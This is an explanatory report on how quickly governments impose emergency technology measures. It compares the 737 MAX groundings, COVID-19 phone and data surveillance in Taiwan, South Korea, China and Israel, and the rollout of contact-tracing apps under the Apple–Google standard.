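# How Quickly Governments Impose Coordinated Technology Measures in Emergencies

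## Emergency technology measures and how their speed is measured

An emergency technology measure is a government action to order, ban, build or switch off a technology during a crisis, faster than ordinary procedures would allow. Examples include the contact-tracing apps of 2020 and the US suspension of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Comparing the speed of such measures requires choosing between the date a measure was signed and the date something changed in practice, which can be much later.

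### The legal routes

A government that acts quickly in an emergency usually relies on an emergency power, which is legal authority to act at once, without the usual legislative or rule-making steps. The best-known emergency powers are in constitutions. About 90 percent of constitutions have emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* explains that these provisions let a government limit some rights and concentrate decisions in the central executive.

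Governments often do not need a formal state of emergency, though. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, counted 101 states that had declared one over the pandemic by mid-June 2020 and 79 that had not. They point out that human rights law already permits heavy restrictions in a health crisis, and that a declaration mainly adds speed. Regulators of a single sector can also have their own narrower emergency powers, as in the aviation case below.

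Governments can impose a measure through four legal routes, which tend to be slower when more people have to agree. The quickest is an order to one firm, which needs one official to sign and one company to comply. Even a single order can affect many users if the firm is a chokepoint, meaning one that many users depend on. The next quickest is an emergency regulation, which lets an agency bind every firm or user in a class without the consultation that a normal rule requires.

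An expedited statute needs a parliamentary majority. Hungary's parliament passed such a statute on 30 March 2020, 19 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from the democracy-research institute V-Dem, describes the law as giving the prime minister indefinite rule by decree. The usual guard against indefinite powers is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it.

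Unless it already exists, an international agreement is normally the slowest route, because several governments have to negotiate it. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which have 196 parties, the WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and declared COVID-19 one on 30 January 2020, a month after China's first report. The regulations are a prepared measure, meaning a law, text, system or agreement drafted or built before the crisis in which governments use it. Preparation sped up the alarm but not the national responses. States of emergency stayed rare for weeks afterwards, and Lundgren and colleagues found that nearly all of them came in a single month from early March.

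### Four clocks and the choice of trigger

Four quantities describe the speed and life of a measure:

- Time to order runs from the trigger, the event that starts the clock, to a binding decision.
- Time to effect runs from the trigger until the measure works in practice.
- Time to coordination runs from the trigger until several governments apply a common or mutually recognised measure. Many measures never get that far.
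- Duration runs from the day a measure takes force to the day it ends.

All but the last depend on the trigger, and the choice of trigger can change the result by months. Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and Oulhote (2021), in *The global viralization of policies*, recorded when 165 countries closed their schools nationally in early 2020. The average closure came 77 days after China alerted the WHO on 31 December 2019, 45 days after the WHO's emergency declaration, and 15 days after a country's own first reported case. A writer can therefore make governments look slow or quick for the same closures by choosing a different trigger.

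When days are counted from either of the two starting dates shared by all countries, the standard deviation is about 7 days. When they are counted from each country's first case, it is more than 16 days, and 14 countries closed their schools before reporting any cases. Governments seem to have followed a common calendar more than their own case counts.

No general rule determines which event to measure a government's speed from. One fair choice is the earliest event on which the government could reasonably have acted, but in hindsight, earlier and earlier events seem to have justified action.

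### A worked example: the Boeing 737 MAX

The timing of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner's grounding in March 2019 is well documented, in places to the hour. The fault lay in MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. Incorrect sensor readings could cause MCAS to force the aircraft into a dive, according to a Business Jet Traveler report on an emergency directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA issued the directive on 7 November 2018, after the first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October, killed all 189 people on board, but it allowed the fleet to keep flying.

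On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed at 8:44 a.m. local time and killed 157 people. China's regulator released its statement at 9:50 the next morning, according to Gandolfo's *China to Suspend All Boeing 737 Max 8 Flights After Fatal Crashes* (2019). Allowing for time zones, the time to order was about 20 hours. The deadline was 6 p.m. the same day, so the time to effect was about 28 hours. The regulator "asked" airlines to comply, in the wording of Reuters' *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes* (2019), but a request with a deadline from their own regulator is close enough to an order. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, suspended all flights of the type in Europe from 19:00 UTC on 12 March.

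The FAA came last of the three, although it had certified the aircraft. On 11 March it sent foreign regulators a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) about its support for the investigation. It continued to defend the aircraft's safety while, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) put it, regulators from "dozens of countries" grounded their fleets. It issued its own emergency order on 13 March.

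| Regulator | Ban in force, from the second crash | Ban in force, from the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 28 hours | 133 days |
| EU | about 61 hours | 134 days |
| United States | at most about 87 hours | 135 days |

China acted about three times as fast as the United States, measured from the second crash. Measured from the first crash, the two countries took almost the same time, and neither looks fast. Both columns are correct, but the first measures how quickly regulators acted once they suspected a pattern, while the second measures how long the aircraft type kept flying after the fault first killed people.

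The FAA already had the legal authority on 11 March to issue the grounding order it issued on 13 March. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on a standing statute that lets the agency's head issue immediately effective orders on finding a safety emergency. By the FAA's account, it acted on 13 March because wreckage and refined satellite tracking data now indicated similarities between the two crashes. EASA (2019) had required less evidence, acting because it could not exclude a shared cause. Boeing also recommended a grounding on 13 March, and by then the FAA was conspicuously isolated, so the new data may not fully explain the timing.

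A flight ban is about the easiest kind of measure to put into effect. The FAA let airborne aircraft finish their flights but forbade them to take off again, and carriers that disobeyed risked losing their certificates. When a government has to build something, such as a contact-tracing app, its order takes much longer to have an effect.

Ending the ban took far longer than imposing it. The order had no sunset clause and was to stay in force until the FAA found the emergency over, which it did in November 2020, some 20 months later. The agency's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the ban because an ordinary airworthiness directive had taken its place. The directive required corrective action on each aircraft before its next flight, and operators also had to retrain their pilots.

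### Agreement or imitation

By the middle of that week much of the world had banned the same aircraft, mostly through parallel adoption, in which governments take similar measures at about the same time without an agreement. Flight Safety Foundation listed regulators from Ethiopia to Australia that had acted much as EASA did. Thailand's regulator made a separate decision on the larger MAX 9, effective 14 March, because it saw no clear cause for the crashes and no evident safeguards from the manufacturer or the country that had certified the design (CAAT, 2019). The EU is a partial exception. Its members already had a common agency, so one directive covered them all, and time to coordination inside the EU was the same 61 hours. For the world as a whole, time to coordination has no end point because there was no common measure.

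Governments that act in parallel can choose different scopes for their measures (China's first announcement covered only the MAX 8), and each can lift its measure when it likes. The advantage is that no government has to wait for a negotiation.

*Prioritizing public health?*, a study of stay-at-home orders in Africa, lists four mechanisms from earlier research that could lead governments to adopt similar policies without agreeing to do so: learning, normative pressure, competition and coercion. The pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to follow this process day by day, largely because of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, by Hale, Angrist and colleagues, describes how more than 400 volunteers coded policies in over 180 countries on 19 indicators, with a second coder reviewing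 each entry.

For most indicators, the tracker records the days a policy is in place rather than the day the government announced it, so it cannot give time to order directly. It also does not measure enforcement or compliance, and therefore cannot establish time to effect. Its categories are coarse, so Britain and France received the same score for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although only France required people to fill in a form before leaving home.

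*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) uses the tracker to study 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It examines whether the countries timed their restrictions according to need or by imitating one another. Almost 80 percent of them adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March, despite large differences in their outbreaks, populations and hospitals.

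Their tool was an event-history model, which estimates the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted a measure go on to do so:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX)

Here t is the number of days since a country's first confirmed case, h₀ is a baseline rate, and X stands for the country's characteristics, each with a weight β. The results are reported as hazard ratios, where 1 means that a characteristic makes no difference and a value above 1 means that it is associated with faster adoption. The key characteristic was the number of countries in the same region that had already adopted the measure. Its hazard ratio was 1.32 (95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54), so each additional adopter in the region was associated with an adoption rate about a third higher. A country's own death rate predicted little. More democratic countries adopted slightly more slowly, but they were also more sensitive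 to what their neighbours did.

Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that, apart from population density, the number of earlier adopters in the region predicted a government's speed better than local need did. This seems broadly right, with some reservations. Countries with more hospital beds also moved more slowly, which looks like a response to local circumstances. The number of earlier adopters may also partly reflect the alarm felt across Europe in mid-March, because the model measures time from each country's first case, while that number can only rise as the calendar advances. The main results held when the researchers added the WHO's pandemic announcement of 11 March to the model, but one date only roughly represents a month of frightening news. Some governments may have been reacting to outbreaks in neighbouring countries rather than copying those countries' measures.

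Data from 183 countries are consistent with their account. Hale and colleagues found the same two-week cluster, and most governments had stepped up their response before their country's tenth COVID-19 death. Later decisions to relax restrictions did not converge in the same way.

### The cases that nobody studies

Sebhatu and colleagues included countries that never adopted a given measure, and their model treated those countries as not yet having adopted it when the study ended. Case histories, by contrast, usually begin with a measure that somebody took. Crises in which governments did nothing leave no order whose date can be recorded and rarely become well known, so famous cases over-represent crises in which governments acted. An average over such cases can indicate how fast governments act when they do act, but not how likely they are to act.

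*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the natural disasters that struck 85 countries with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. It found no general association between the number or severity of disasters and policy improvement. These findings are only loosely comparable to emergency orders, because the study covers slow reforms over several years and relies on governments' own progress reports. Still, they are evidence against the common assumption that a bad enough shock produces action by itself.

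The 737 MAX is an example of both government action and inaction. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA had a directive describing how the software could bring an aircraft down, and it had the legal power to ground the fleet that same day, but it did so only after a second crash. Without that second crash, the Lion Air case would not appear in lists of emergency measures.

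## Phone and travel data in early 2020: Taiwan, South Korea, China and Israel

In the first three months of 2020, four governments used data that they or private companies already held to find people who might have COVID-19, or to keep them at home. Taiwan linked its health-insurance records to its immigration records. South Korea used card payments and phone locations. China connected state and telecoms databases to two phone apps that most people already had. Israel used a counter-terrorism phone-tracking system belonging to its domestic security service, the Shin Bet. The governments acted separately and used their tools for different purposes, so even "parallel adoption" describes their actions only loosely.

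The table counts days from China's alert to the WHO on 31 December 2019, a trigger that all four share.

| Measure | In use from | Days after the alert | Legal basis at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: travel history on insurance cards | 27 January | 27 | standing disease-control and data-protection acts |
| Taiwan: phone monitoring of quarantine | 29 January | 29 | the same acts |
| China: Hangzhou health code | 11 February | 42 | standing emergency and disease-control laws |
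| Israel: Shin Bet contact tracing | 17 March | 77 | emergency regulations |
| South Korea: automated tracing system | late March | about 85 | disease-control act, amended after 2015 |

The best-known figures for these systems (one day, 72 hours and ten minutes) are much shorter. They measure how long a piece of technical work took after someone had decided to do it.

### Taiwan's insurance cards and quarantine fence

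Taiwan has a single public health insurer, and doctors open a patient's records by reading an insurance card. On 27 January, the insurer and the immigration agency added each patient's travel over the previous 14 days to these records, so that doctors would see an alert about anyone back from an affected area. Wang, Ng and Brook (2020), in *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*, say the work took one day. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for the agencies involved, say in *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* that it took "just a few days". Neither figure includes the time taken to extend access to all hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. They had access from 18 February, three weeks after the link, according to the dated list of actions published with the 2020 article.

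Accounts also differ on how long the online health declaration for arriving travellers took to develop. Wang and colleagues say it was built in 72 hours, while Lo and colleagues count two weeks from the first ideas to a finished system.

Taiwan also used phones to enforce home quarantine, and was probably the first government to do so, according to The Star's *Covid-19* (2020). Officials began on 29 January with government-issued phones. From February they relied on signals between phones and nearby masts, with the cooperation of every licensed mobile operator. According to *Combined the "Entry Quarantine System" and "Digital Fencing Tracking System"* (2020), by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, the system alerted the phone's holder, the health and civil-affairs departments and the local police if the phone left the quarantine address. The planners had considered a smartphone app but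 expected its approval to take too long.

Officials penalised 720 of 175,720 people, or about 0.4 percent, for breaking quarantine, but this count leaves out breaches that nobody noticed. Of the 356 imported cases that Taiwan had confirmed by the end of June, 150 tested positive during their 14-day quarantine, so the electronic fence was monitoring a fair number of infected people. It is hard to tell how much the fence contributed, because Taiwan had also closed its borders to most foreigners, rationed masks and sent village officials to check on people at home.

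The legal basis for Taiwan's digital fence was disputed. On 9 April 2020 the Ministry of Justice told legislators that the Communicable Disease Control Act authorised the fence and that the Personal Data Protection Act supplied the procedure. Critics objected that the government was bypassing its surveillance statute. According to *Cell site location information helps digital fencing against COVID-19 pandemic*, the ministry replied that the statute did not apply because the fence had nothing to do with criminal investigations, and the government promised to switch the fence off when the pandemic ended.

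By January 2021 the authorities had extended the monitoring to check whether people under quarantine or health observation were entering places such as a concert venue. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2021) argued that neither the disease-control act nor the special COVID-19 act regulated electronic monitoring. Another Taipei Times commentary that June, more than a year after the electronic fence began, suggested that the special act might cover the flagging of insurance cards, since it allows "other necessary disease prevention measures" against people who break quarantine or intend to.

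### South Korea's tracing law

In 2015, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) spread through South Korea's hospitals. Parliament then amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act so that health officials could demand the phone locations, card payments and other records of patients and suspected patients. Officials already had this power when COVID-19 arrived, so they did not need a decree.

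At first, South Korea had no quick way to use patients' phone and card data. Korean investigations start with an interview, but patients may forget things, leave them out or lie, as *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers* notes. Investigators therefore check the patient's account against card records, camera footage and phone data. As cases rose and workloads grew, the disease-control agency and the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport built the Epidemiological Investigation Support System. *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies* describes how the system automatically collects a patient's phone locations and card transactions and helps investigators work out where the patient went. It went into service about two months after the country's first case.

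Korean officials reported that the government's own system cut the time for tracing a patient's movements from about a day to ten minutes. The figure almost certainly excludes the patient interview and the later calls to contacts, so it covers only one step of tracing.

By 12 July 2021, investigators had failed to establish the route of infection in 21.4 percent of South Korea's 169,146 cases. *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* compares this with 60.9 percent in Japan, where the government was reluctant to use personal data as South Korea did. South Korea's software and the law behind it probably explain only part of the gap, because Japan had more infections for much of the period and tracing gets harder as cases multiply.

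During an outbreak in 2020, South Korea's government collected the names, addresses, phone numbers and locations of people who had spent more than 30 minutes in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to this only on 25 April 2024, about four years later, according to the case database COVID and Constitutionalism.

### China's health codes

China's health codes spread faster than any other measure in this group. *Public Voice via Social Media* records that Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, launched one on 7 February 2020. Shenzhen followed on 9 February, and the city of Hangzhou, which had set up a task force on 6 February, launched its own on 11 February. *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (Zhang, 2022) reports that over 200 cities had similar schemes within a few weeks and that all 31 provincial governments adopted them in 39 days.

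The developers could build on software already in use. Alibaba, the technology group based in Hangzhou, supplied the algorithm and ran the code inside Alipay, its payment app. According to *Living in the era of codes*, Alipay's version grew out of an internal system that companies used to monitor staff returning to work. Elsewhere the codes often ran inside WeChat, the messaging app of Alibaba's rival Tencent. Nobody had to persuade the public to install a new app, and in some parts of Hangzhou 95.2 percent of people had applied for a code within 72 hours.

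A user entered personal details, symptoms and recent travel. The system compared these with government databases, including lists of close contacts and location records from the three big telecoms companies, and returned a code in one of three colours. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant fourteen. The code was formally voluntary, but people needed a green one to enter shops, schools, hospitals and stations. Each local government ran its own version, so the code spread across China in those 39 days more as a model that cities copied than as a single national system.

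In China, three existing laws, on emergencies, infectious diseases and public-health emergencies, allowed agencies to collect personal data without consent. The country's first comprehensive data-protection law took effect only in November 2021, and it also waives the consent requirement in a health emergency.

In June 2022, officials in Henan province misused health codes in the way privacy advocates had warned about. Several rural banks there had frozen withdrawals, and when depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, their codes turned red. The news site Sixth Tone reported that 1,317 depositors were affected. The city's anti-corruption authority found that officials had changed the codes deliberately and punished five of them, according to Reuters's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). A national health official then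 said the codes were only for epidemic control. Within about three weeks, more depositors had red codes, and many of these turned green as soon as the holder called a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Most public places stopped checking codes in December 2022, when China ended its zero-COVID policy.

### Israel's Shin Bet programme

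*Temporal clustering of disorder events during the COVID-19 pandemic* dates Israel's first confirmed case to 21 February 2020. *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, by the State Comptroller of Israel, the public auditor, dates the government's authorisation of the Shin Bet to 15 March. *Judicial review of digital tracking measures in coronavirus outbreak* (Elkin-Koren, 2020) dates the emergency regulations to 16 March. Tracking began on 17 March. Measured from the first case, the time to order was 23 or 24 days and the time to effect was 25. Tracking began within one or two days of the order because the Shin Bet did not have to build anything first.

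Israel's health ministry gave the Shin Bet the name, identity number and phone number of each person who tested positive. The Shin Bet reconstructed the person's movements over the previous 14 days and identified anyone who had been within about two metres of that person for at least 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those contacts and told them to isolate at home for 14 days.

A lawyer challenged the regulations on 18 March. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), Israel's Supreme Court ordered the next day that the tracking stop at noon on 24 March unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had set up committees to oversee it. The court also blocked a parallel scheme for the police to use phone locations to enforce quarantine. The Knesset formed the committees on the day of the deadline. The government then replaced the regulations with a decision under the Shin Bet's 2002 statute. That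 law lets the government give the agency extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests" if a Knesset subcommittee consents. The subcommittee held five debates and approved the decision until 30 April.

On 26 April the court gave its main ruling. It accepted the 2002 statute as a basis for the first weeks of tracking but refused to let the government keep relying on it. The Shin Bet could continue after 30 April only if the Knesset passed a law, preferably a temporary one, although the judges allowed a few weeks' extension while legislation was under way. The first round of tracking ended on 8 June.

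Infections rose again, and the second round of tracking started on 1 July under a new law. The Comptroller dates the law to that day, while Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) gives 21 July as the date it took effect, probably because a stopgap act preceded the full one. The law let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, but only if it had no suitable alternative. People could appeal against an order to isolate but had to stay isolated until they had an answer.

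The law also had a sunset clause, under which it was due to expire on 23 January 2021. But the Knesset had dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget, and Israeli law automatically prolongs expiring acts around an election, so the law stayed in force without a vote.

On 1 March 2021 the court ruled six to one that the government's renewals had been unreasonable and disproportionate. It left the law standing, but from 14 March the Shin Bet could track the contacts of only those patients who refused to give the information themselves. This appears to have reduced the tracking drastically. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) reports that about 4,500 of 720,000 patients, or 0.6 percent, refused to cooperate between September 2020 and mid-April 2021.

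### How well the Israeli tracking worked

By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients, and 17,719 of those contacts (3.5 percent) proved to be infected. The system thus sent about 28 people into quarantine for each infected person it found. Among contacts whom patients named in interviews, about 24 percent were infected. The Shin Bet later reported that its rate had improved to 4.6 percent, and the health ministry calculated 7.3 percent for the second round after adjusting for relatives and duplicates.

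These percentages are not error rates, since a person who really did sit beside a patient for half an hour may never catch the virus. Three in four of the contacts identified through interviews never tested positive either. The 2021 case produced more direct evidence of error. About 40 percent of the messages that officials examined proved unjustified, often because the system had matched people on different floors of one building. *Abuse of power?*, from All Israel News, quotes Justice Isaac Amit referring to almost 400,000 people wrongly quarantined, and to 1.2 million lost working days if each needed three days to get released. If officials mainly examined messages that people had disputed, 40 percent is too high for messages as a whole. Amit's total is best treated as a rough estimate, but even half of it would be almost 200,000 people.

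The Shin Bet defended its tracking by saying it found patients whom nobody else would have found. It told the Comptroller that tracking alone had identified 59,326 infected people, or 35.8 percent of the total, according to The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*. That share later fell. Lincoln Daily News (2021) gives 7 percent as of December 2020, and All Israel News gives 9 percent for January 2021. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but by then Israel had thousands of human interviewers, and the tool had become less useful as they took over its work.

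### Earlier outbreaks and ready databases as explanations

A common explanation for these governments' speed is that earlier epidemics had prepared them and that they already had the data. The part about data holds up well, because in all four places the crucial records or software existed before the virus, mostly for reasons unrelated to disease. Lo and colleagues say Taiwan built its insurance cards to prevent misuse of medical services and make prescribing safer. Alipay existed to move money, and the Shin Bet's system existed to catch terrorists.

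Earlier outbreaks explain less, and their influence varied by country. It is clearest in South Korea, where MERS led to a specific legal power that officials used five years later. In Taiwan, the memory of SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2003, seems to have shaped the choice of tool. Infected travellers had concealed where they had been during that epidemic, and a hospital had shut down because of undeclared patients, so showing doctors patients' travel history closed a known gap. SARS had also left Taiwan with a standing command centre for epidemics. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* attributes part of China's general strategy to SARS, but the health code itself came from a technology company's staff-monitoring system. Israel had no comparable earlier epidemic, yet it began using its tool 25 days after its first case.

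South Korea had the best-prepared law of the four, but the table at the start of this section shows that it was the last to have its main system running. Preparing the law had not produced the software, though the late date understates how ready the country was, because its investigators could use the same records from the beginning, only more slowly.

These four governments all acted, so their cases also cannot show that databases were enough. Many other states had mobile networks and insurance records in January 2020 but did not use them in these ways. Research that the Israeli judges cited found Israel's use of a security service exceptional by international standards. Governments' responses differed at least partly because of what each was willing to do with the data and what its law, courts and public would accept.

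### The judges' reasoning on lives and privacy

The public-health argument for tracking is that contacts who are told quickly can isolate before infecting others. The Israeli government told the court that interviews had become impractical as cases multiplied. It said that it had looked for alternatives, but that private companies' technology was inadequate, large international firms had not agreed to help, and the police lacked the Shin Bet's abilities. It conceded that tracking seriously infringed privacy, but argued that the right to life and the survival of the economy outweighed this.

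President Esther Hayut of Israel's Supreme Court accepted that the tool made a real contribution to saving lives, and she held that an epidemic could count as a matter of national security if it posed a severe and imminent danger. But she considered a danger imminent only if the government had no real chance to develop a better alternative before it struck. That condition became harder to meet as time passed. In mid-March 2020 the government could say that it had no time. By late April the Knesset had had weeks to debate a law, and by March 2021 the state had had a year to prepare and had both interviewers and a vaccine. The Comptroller found that interviewers completed 89 percent of their investigations even at the January 2021 peak, so the claim that they could not cope was much weaker than it had been at the start.

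Hayut considered the harm to privacy especially grave because the state was using a secret service's tools on citizens who meant it no harm, and because the tracking was compulsory and largely hidden. Justice Noam Sohlberg agreed with the result but thought the loss of privacy tolerable, since people already share their location data widely. He also considered protecting one's family and neighbours from infection to be part of human dignity itself. The public was also divided. *Who is following me?* (Golan, Bord and Satran, 2022) reports a survey of 741 adults in which 47.1 percent saw phone tracking as harmful to privacy and 24.4 percent said it made them feel safer.

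The court trusted the legislative process, and one episode supported that trust. After the judges froze the police scheme, the government presented it to the Knesset as a bill. A committee heard from privacy and health experts over four meetings, reservations grew, and the government dropped the scheme in April 2020. The process worked less well with the July law. Parliament included safeguards, but the government renewed the tracking almost automatically and put little effort into alternatives. Verfassungsblog's analysis suggests that having the Shin Bet available removed the incentive to develop anything else. This seems plausible, since it is hard to give up a tool that works immediately for one that does not exist yet.

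The objection that such powers spread to other uses has the strongest support in Zhengzhou, where officials used a disease-control system to stop a protest. Israel's record contains nothing on that scale. The Comptroller found that the Shin Bet broke its own privacy rules in four incidents, but that it deleted data on schedule and limited access to a few dozen employees. The measure itself persisted in Israel, where the government later proposed to track patients' phones again. The Comptroller, quoted in Ynet's *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*, objected, citing the same 3.5 percent figure he had published about a year before.

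## Contact-tracing apps in 2020

A contact-tracing app records which phones come near its user's phone and warns the user if the owner of one of them later tests positive. Countries such as Israel tracked phones using existing records, but an app produced nothing until a government had built it and many people had installed it. Singapore released TraceTogether, the model for several later apps, on 20 March 2020, 80 days after China's alert to the WHO. Dozens of governments released their own apps within the year, but finding contacts with them proved much harder than launching them.

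### How a Bluetooth app finds contacts

Most of these apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. They worked in five steps:

1. Each phone broadcasts a random code and replaces it every 15 minutes or so, which makes it hard for strangers to follow the phone.
2. Phones nearby store the codes they receive, with the time and the strength of the signal.
3. The app estimates distance from the signal strength and adds up the time spent close together. Many European apps counted a contact as risky after 15 minutes within two metres.
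4. A user who tests positive agrees to upload codes from the phone. The health authority usually has to confirm the test result first, so that nobody can raise a false alarm.
5. The system looks for matching codes and warns the users concerned, who are then supposed to isolate or get tested.

Bluetooth signal strength is an unreliable measure of distance. *What Ever Happened to Digital Contact Tracing?* (Kissick, Setzer and Schulz, 2020) describes tests of a version of TraceTogether in which the signal between people at a table was much weaker if their phones were in their pockets. Sometimes the signal grew stronger as people moved apart, perhaps because metal shelves reflected it.

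The two main designs differed in where contacts were identified. In a centralised design, the patient uploads the codes that their phone received from others. A government server, which can link those codes to users, then identifies the contacts. In a decentralised design, the patient uploads the codes that their own phone sent. Every other phone downloads these codes and compares them with the ones it has received, so the government does not learn who met whom.

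Supporters of central storage argued that the data would help epidemiologists, while privacy researchers feared that governments would use it for other purposes, according to *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of 34 countries by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The French government argued that the decentralised design was less private because it sends encrypted information about infected people to every user's phone. That is a weakness, but a central database exposes far more people if someone misuses it.

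TraceTogether combined the two designs. Records of a user's contacts stayed on the phone until the user tested positive and agreed to share them with the health ministry. But users had to register with a phone number and a national identity number, so the ministry could identify the people in those records.

### The first launches

TraceTogether had reached 1.4 million phones by late May 2020, about a quarter of Singapore's population. It worked badly on iPhones, which suspended Bluetooth scanning when the app ran in the background. The government then introduced a wearable token that recorded contacts without a phone. In a ten-day hospital trial in May 2020, TraceTogether detected none of the contacts that medical records showed for 18 doctors, while a wearable location tag detected 97 percent, according to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness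 of digital contact tracing interventions*. The trial was too small to establish on its own that the app was ineffective, but its results are consistent with other reports of technical problems.

Australia announced its app, COVIDSafe, on 14 April and had it in the app stores 12 days later, according to *Comparative analysis of China's Health Code, Australia's COVIDSafe and New Zealand's COVID Tracer Surveillance Apps*. Australia could move this fast because Singapore had published the software behind TraceTogether for others to reuse. But COVIDSafe also inherited TraceTogether's iPhone problem, and on some devices it worked only about a quarter of the time.

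Australia also legislated quickly. COVIDSafe launched on 26 April with interim privacy rules under the Biosecurity Act, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *COVIDSafe legislation*. The government published a draft bill on 5 May and introduced it on 12 May, and both houses of the Australian Parliament had passed it by 14 May, according to Thomson Reuters' *Parliament Passes COVIDSafe Privacy Legislation*. The *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* received assent the next day, ten days after the draft and 19 days after the launch. Among other things, the Act made it a crime for employers to require staff to use the app.

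### How Apple and Google set a common standard

On 10 April 2020, Apple and Google, whose operating systems run almost all smartphones, announced that they would build contact tracing into those systems. They released the tool for health authorities' apps 40 days later, on 20 May. An app that used it could scan for other phones in the background, even on an iPhone. In return, the companies required governments to let phones do the matching and barred the app from collecting location data.

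*Digital Contact Tracing Against COVID-19 in Europe* (Blasimme, Ferretti and Vayena, 2021) traces Apple and Google's design to DP-3T, a protocol that a group of European academics developed after some of them had left a rival project to build a centralised system. The companies' contribution was to put a design of this kind on nearly every phone.

A government that preferred to store contact data centrally could still build its own app, but the app would work poorly on iPhones. Apple and Google refused to change their systems to help such apps, citing users' privacy. Germany gave up its centralised plan in late April and launched its Corona-Warn-App on 16 June. Italy switched to a decentralised design after failing to make a centralised one work with Apple's software.

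Britain took longer to change course. On 5 May it began a trial of a centralised app on the Isle of Wight. According to Kissick and colleagues, the app registered only one in 25 contacts on iPhones. The government abandoned it on 18 June. Its replacement, the NHS COVID-19 app, used the Apple–Google system and launched in England and Wales on 24 September, 100 days after Germany's app.

France refused to switch to a decentralised design and released its centralised app, StopCovid, on 2 June after a long dispute with Apple. Three weeks later, 68 users had reported a positive test and only 14 people had received a warning. The government replaced StopCovid with TousAntiCovid in October but kept the central server.

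By the time of Blasimme and colleagues' study, 19 of the 27 EU countries had a national app, and all of those except France and Hungary had chosen a decentralised one. Worldwide, the Ada Lovelace Institute found a smaller majority, with decentralised apps in 15 of the 25 countries for which it had the information.

No treaty produced this convergence, though European bodies tried to steer it. In mid-April a network of national digital-health authorities published a shared list of requirements that favoured storing data on phones, and on 17 April the European Commission issued guidance on limiting the data that apps collected. Governments remained free to choose either design. Both documents appeared within about a week of the companies' announcement, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which had more influence. But the companies' control over phones is the better explanation,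 because Britain and Italy changed course after technical trouble with iPhones, and Canada and Saudi Arabia chose the Apple–Google system although no EU guidance applied to them.

Apple and Google were a chokepoint, but in this case they set terms for governments instead of taking orders from them. Governments made separate decisions, but many ended up with the same technical measure because the two companies offered only one that worked well. This result falls between parallel adoption and agreement.

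### Borders in Europe and the United States

At first, apps that shared a standard did not work across borders. A German phone compared its stored codes with a list from Germany's server, so it could not warn its owner about contact with an infected user of Italy's app. The EU's interoperability gateway, which opened in October 2020, solved this by passing the lists between national servers. Blasimme and colleagues name nine countries with linked apps: Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. France, whose app had a different design, was not among them.

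How long coordination took depends on what counts as a common measure. Several European countries had apps on the same standard by mid-June, about 24 weeks after China's alert, but did not make those apps recognise one another's users until October, about 42 weeks after the alert.

The United States never had a national app. Apple and Google encouraged each country to build only one, but the federal government left the decision to the states. When Kissick and colleagues surveyed the states in July 2020, five had apps that relied on location data, only four planned to use the Apple–Google system, and most planned no app. North Dakota had launched Care19 on 7 April, adapting it from an app that football fans used to follow one another to a championship game. Care19 sent location data to Foursquare, a location-data company, despite a promise not to share data with third parties. Utah paid $2.75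 million for an app with which only about 200 people agreed to share their location, and decided in July to turn off its tracking.

By the Ada Lovelace Institute's count, 19 of the 50 states had released an app by December 2020. Even with a technical standard for how to build an app, a state government might not want one.

### The objection to private control

Critics objected that two companies had made a public health decision that belonged to governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister, called it "highly abnormal" for company policy to limit a democratic state's technical choices. Michael Veale, a digital-rights academic quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought the system was good for individual privacy but said the power behind it "should give us sleepless nights".

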